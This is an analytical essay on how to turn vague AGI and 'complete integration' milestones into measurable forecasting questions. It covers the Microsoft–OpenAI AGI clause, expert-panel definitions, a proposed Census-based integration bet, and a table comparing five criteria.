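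In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the procedure had not changed.

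Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement so that most of the money no longer depended on the answer. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until the end of 2030, however far the technology had advanced by then. The percentage stayed the same, but the companies set an upper limit on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* lists the same terms. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the clause is dead.

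So two companies with good lawyers and direct access to the technology chose calendar dates over a verdict on AGI. They may have had other reasons, since the new agreement also lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. The history shows that having someone rule on whether AGI has arrived is a poor substitute for a workable definition, though it doesn't prove that nobody can write one.

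The Forecasting Research Institute also relies on a panel, because it counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panellists agree that it exists. No single company controls that vote. But a question about what a panel will decide differs from one about what will happen. Respondents expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario when the time came, which AIgazine reported as 23% odds of rapid AI progress by 2030. Someone who is sure that 23% of panellists will choose that scenario thinks there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute once confused the two questions itself and corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

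Judging whether a transition criterion has been met also requires data. *The Agentic Economy* warns that there are no comparable worldwide figures yet on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it. A forecaster who wants to use integration as a criterion will probably have to persuade a statistics office to start a new survey.

### "Complete integration" as a question with an answer

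With these choices made, the two forecasters could replace their original bet with this one:

> In both 2039 and 2040, will processes that run through AI by default account for at least 80% of the hours that people worked in the United States in 2026, and at least half of those hours in every major sector?

They would also have to agree on some terms:

- A system counts as AI if it learned the task from data. Software that only follows rules written by programmers does not count, whatever its supplier calls it.
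- A process runs through AI by default if at least nine in ten cases go through AI and people check no more than a fifth of them. The process must cost no more than it did in 2026, after inflation, and produce no more serious errors.
- Processes at new organisations count in place of the ones they replaced. Work that disappears without a successor counts as not integrated.
- The Census Bureau measures the shares in an annual survey, and independent auditors inspect a random sample of employers. If the bureau has not published both years' figures by the end of 2041, the bet is void.

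The invented economy with the slow courts would fail this test. Its weighted mean of 81% is high enough, but courts and government are far below half. Every sector must reach at least half because below that level most of its work is still done without AI, and it would be odd to call the economy integrated. The overall figure of 80% has no comparable justification, so the forecasters should ask about other levels too.

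A forecaster can start to answer the new question by extending the panel's forecast that AI's share of hours will rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 18% in 2030. On that forecast, the odds (the share divided by the remainder) grow about fivefold in five years, from 0.043 to 0.22. An 80% share means odds of 4, about 18 times the 2030 level. If the odds keep multiplying at the same pace, as they do on an S-shaped curve, the share reaches 80% in about 2039. But the panel was forecasting assisted hours, and running a process through AI by default is a much higher standard. These figures suggest that integration by 2040 is less likely than not, although the curve rests on only two points and most forecasters have been too cautious about AI so far.

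The new question is less ambitious than the old one because it allows a fifth of the work to stay outside, so it drops the word "complete", and because it ignores work that people invent after 2026. Since the survey measures only what happens inside organisations, every hospital could pass while sending results to family doctors as scanned letters. A second question could cover conventions by asking what share of records the receiving institution can use without translating them. Combining the two into a single score would be a mistake, as *The Agentic Economy* argues about its own indicators, because the total would hide which one was behind.

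The biggest drawback of making the threshold concrete is that it loses meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an AI researcher who thinks that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people worry about. The new bet has the same problem. People who talk about complete integration want to know when society will have changed beyond recognition, but the survey can measure only how work passes through offices. Firms might also route cases through AI in name only, to satisfy auditors or shareholders.

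Two forecasters can agree on a measurement and disagree about its importance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is how much one can infer about human-level AI from benchmark scores. Better benchmarks would not settle that disagreement, just as a better survey of working hours would not settle whether integration is what makes AI transformative.

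### Five criteria compared

The rival criteria have different gaps. In the table below, the capability threshold is the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, and the growth criterion is Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. The dependence criterion comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

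| Requirement | Capability threshold | Complete integration, as usually stated | Rewritten version | Growth criterion | Dependence criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and institutions | AI systems on sale | "Important" institutions, with no list | US employers of 2026 and their successors | World economy | Leading AI company |
| Variable and unit | Share of non-physical tasks at which AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile | None | Share of 2026 working hours | Yearly output, after inflation | Which loss the company would prefer |
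| Combining sectors | Every occupation must pass | Every institution must pass | Weighted mean, plus a minimum for each sector | Sum of all output | One occupation in one company |
| Threshold and reason | 90% of tasks, a round number | 100%, with no independent reason | 80%, a round number; half in each sector, so that AI is the normal method | 130% of the previous peak, a round number | The point where AI is worth more than the engineers |
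| Cost, reliability, supervision | At most five times human cost; supervision open | None | Limits on all three | Not needed | The company weighs them itself |
| Attribution to AI | Not needed | Assumed | Built into the count, but not for wider effects | Missing | Built in |
| Duration | None | None | Two annual surveys | One year | None |
| Data, judge and date | Majority of a panel, before 2100 | None | Census survey with audits, 2040 | Output statistics, any year | The company's private preference; date left to the forecast |

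The growth criterion has the best data, since statistics offices already measure output, but it can't distinguish AI from other causes of growth. The dependence criterion has the best reason for its threshold but the worst evidence, because no company will fire its programmers to find out whether it could manage without them. An observer has to infer the answer from what the company pays for programmers and for AI. The capability threshold needs the fewest changes. Adding a rule on supervision and replacing "every occupation" with a large majority would leave its basic idea intact.

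Complete integration, as people usually state it, meets almost none of the requirements. The rewritten version shows that the problem is the wording rather than the subject, because integration can be measured as precisely as capability with a funded survey. But that version fixes the problem by replacing completion with an ordinary level of integration, chosen for convenience.

Better definitions will not bring forecasters into agreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that even though all the experts answered the same questions, roughly half the variation in their answers came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

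Clear criteria can at least show where forecasters disagree. Sarma and colleagues advise forecasters to ask conditional questions. The two forecasters could combine two columns of the table and ask how likely the American economy is to pass the integration test by 2040 if AI meets the capability threshold in 2032. Someone who expects AI to do its own integrating should give a high probability, and someone who expects institutions to take decades should give a low one. Their answers would differ only over how fast institutions change, since both assume the same AI capabilities.
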